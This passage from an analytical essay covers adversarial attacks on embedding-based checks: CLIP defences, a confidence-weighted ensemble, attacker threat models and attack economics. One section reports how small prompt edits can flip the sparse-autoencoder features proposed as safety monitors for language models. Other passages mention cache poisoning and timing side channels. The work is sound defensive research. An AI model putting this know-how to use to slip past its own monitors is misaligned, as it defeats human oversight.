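Few services face attacks on 40% of their inputs, so retraining would be hard to justify on these figures unless a successful attack did far more harm than an ordinary mistake. The methods that alter the input picture look much better, but the attack used only ten gradient steps, compared with up to 7,500 for the illusions. The results also vary between tests. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports an average of 23.9% for TTC and 36.8% for its own method on attacked pictures from five data sets.

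*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports a similar loss of ordinary accuracy from retraining. Across seven data sets, ordinary accuracy averaged 72.7% for CLIP, 51.2% for TeCoA, and 71.6% for the paper's own defence, which works on incoming pictures. That defence still involved a trade-off, as one component slightly raised ordinary accuracy but reduced accuracy against changes of 4/255 or more.

Lei and colleagues call their method "zero-sacrifice" because it is meant to avoid this cost. It combines two public encoders, both retrained on attacked pictures, with a third trained only on ordinary pictures from the task. Each encoder has its own classifier, whose vote has the weight

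c = m × e^(3(m − 0.5)),

where m is the probability it gives to its top label. A classifier that is 90% sure therefore counts about six times as much as one that is 50% sure. The formula adds little, since plain averaging reached 75.8% on attacked pictures in one comparison and the weighted vote 77.7%.

The defence raised average accuracy on attacked pictures from 13% to 86%, and ordinary accuracy from 65% to 94%, for encoders pre-trained on ImageNet and applied to photographs of house numbers. The gain in ordinary accuracy seems to come from the third encoder, which trains on the house-number photographs. In the test on animal pictures, removing that encoder reduced ordinary accuracy to 84.5%, just below the undefended system's 85.0%. The defence's name is also too favourable, because ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fell by an average of 1.9 points in one set of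 tests. The defence more than doubles memory use and increases running time by about 30%.

The voting rule also weakens outside the conditions it was designed for. When Lei and colleagues raised the permitted change from 10/255 to 16/255, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 79% to 58%. They used existing attacks and describe none aimed at the voting rule, although an attacker who knew the rule could try to produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

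Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking for hardness inversion, where a defence appears to do better against an attacker who knows more, as a sign of a weak evaluation. Lei and colleagues' results show this pattern on four of six data sets, where average accuracy was higher when the attacker knew both public encoders than when the attacker knew only one. The pairs of encoders differed between the two tests, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the better-informed attacks weren't as strong as they could have been.

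None of these classification tests measures collisions directly. The attacker in Lei and colleagues' study wants any wrong answer, whereas a forger has to match the embedding of a particular target. Rathbun and colleagues tested attacks with a chosen target, and retraining the encoder stopped most of the damage to LeWorldModel. This result is better evidence for an embedding check, but it covers only small changes in a simple simulated scene.

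### Concept features as safety signals

Researchers have also proposed monitoring language models using features from inside them. A model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers called activations, which are embeddings of the text so far. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts each list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and is trained to rebuild the activations from the few nonzero entries. Researchers label each entry according to the texts that activate it, such as "legal advice", and a monitor could then raise an alarm whenever a particular entry becomes active.

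Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether small changes to a prompt could alter these concept features. They looked for similar prompts with different features and unrelated prompts with similar features. These are the same two failures that lead to collisions in other encoders. In three open models, small changes could usually shift the overall pattern of features and could switch many individual features on or off.

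The language models' own activations seemed to keep the prompt's subject. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations to recognise a broad property, such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the changes, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. This suggests that the instability came more from the SAE than from the language model. The SAE's training does little to encourage stability, since two similar prompts can have quite different features and still allow good reconstructions.

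Some of the instability appears without an adversary. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, only 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, but none of the individual features the researchers had selected ever switched. A single clear feature may therefore be steadier in ordinary use than the overall pattern of active features, though a deliberate search can often change it.

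The study assumes that changing a few words changes the meaning only a little. This is often false, so some of the shifts may have been correct responses to a new meaning. The classifiers could detect changes in broad properties but would miss many finer ones. The classifiers' stability is only limited evidence that they would make better monitors, because the search targeted the SAE and not the classifiers.

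Li and colleagues write that attacks of this kind could help researchers find and discard unreliable features, and that their results aren't a verdict against SAEs. Features can be useful for studying a model when nobody is trying to hide anything, but monitoring is harder when the person writing the prompt benefits if the monitor doesn't flag it.

### Conditions for relying on a check

An operator first has to decide who might want to fool the check, and what that person can submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five situations:

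| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can notice | A goal picture that the robot's user will inspect |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to avoid detection |
| Anything that looks genuine | A photo for a passport application |
| Anything with a particular content | A cache prompt that contains a harmful instruction |
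| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no convincing real example of the first situation, in which an attacker can make only invisible changes, although most papers on defences assumed it. The goal picture comes close, but an attacker might also get the user to accept an ordinary photograph of a plausible wrong goal. A defence against invisible changes gives no assurance in the other four situations.

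The operator also needs to know whether the attacker can respond to the defence. If attackers all use one fixed method, a defender can collect examples and train a detector on them. Morph detectors do very well in this case but much worse on morphs from unfamiliar software. A public encoder is harder to defend because attackers can study it for as long as they like.

The next condition is an adaptive test, in which people who know the defence try seriously to beat it. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that three later papers re-examined and found weaker than reported. The test should also include cruder attacks, since the random lines on MNIST digits needed no knowledge of the model.

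Limiting attempts helps when the attacker has to learn from the system's responses. The query attack on ImageBind took about 19,000 queries per picture, so with a limit of 100 queries per account, an attacker would need about 190 accounts for each picture. A social media site can even ban someone after the first forbidden upload. But limits do little against an attacker who prepares the input on a substitute encoder, and a morph may need only one attempt. Hiding the similarity score isn't enough either, because an attacker can detect a match in a cache from the speed of its reply, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

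Where a false match could do serious harm, something other than the embedding check should examine the content before the system acts. A human reviewer can look at a reported picture, and a model can compare two texts in full. Generating a fresh opening, as Liang and colleagues do, takes less computation but can miss a wrong name or number.

How much work the full comparison adds depends on how often the first check finds a match. A service that scans a million photos with a false match rate of one in a million would send about one innocent photo to a reviewer, unless someone submits many forgeries. A language model that takes 4.4 seconds to judge each cache hit could use up much of the time the cache was meant to save. If the full comparison is impractical and a mistake would be serious, the system shouldn't reuse the cached answer.

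Some uses don't need all of this. For example, when a photo app suggests duplicates and asks before deleting anything, nobody gains from a collision, and the owner sees both pictures before deciding.

### Raising the attacker's cost

An imperfect check can still be useful if it makes attacks take more effort than they are worth. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of software that detects malware from statistical patterns. Its developers often assume that a determined attacker can fool it, and use it against unsophisticated attackers or to decide which files experts should examine first. It works best with features that are hard for malware authors to change. Imperfect spam filters have likewise remained useful for years.

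The argument can be written as a condition. If an attempt costs k, succeeds with probability q and brings a gain G, and failure brings a penalty L, an attacker who cares only about money will be deterred when

q × G < k + (1 − q) × L.

The attack on Amazon's Titan encoder cost about $1.08 per picture and succeeded 42% of the time, so each success cost roughly $2.60. That could deter a spammer who earns a few cents from each picture, but not someone who needs a single forged picture for a fraud worth thousands. Travellers paid at least €15,000 for morphed passports, so the small cost of blending two photos does not deter passport fraud. The risk of arrest might deter it if officials caught morphs often enough.

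An attacker also needs less effort per success when the result can be reused. One planted cache entry can reach everyone who asks a similar question before the entry expires, and one forged picture can go to many accounts. An operator can reduce reuse by deleting old cache entries or, for attacks tuned to one encoder, by replacing the encoder.

An imperfect check can also make a system less safe if people trust it too much, as when a border agency loosens its face recognition threshold after installing a morph detector. The deterrence argument is that an imperfect check is better than none, so it doesn't justify removing an existing human reviewer or stricter test.
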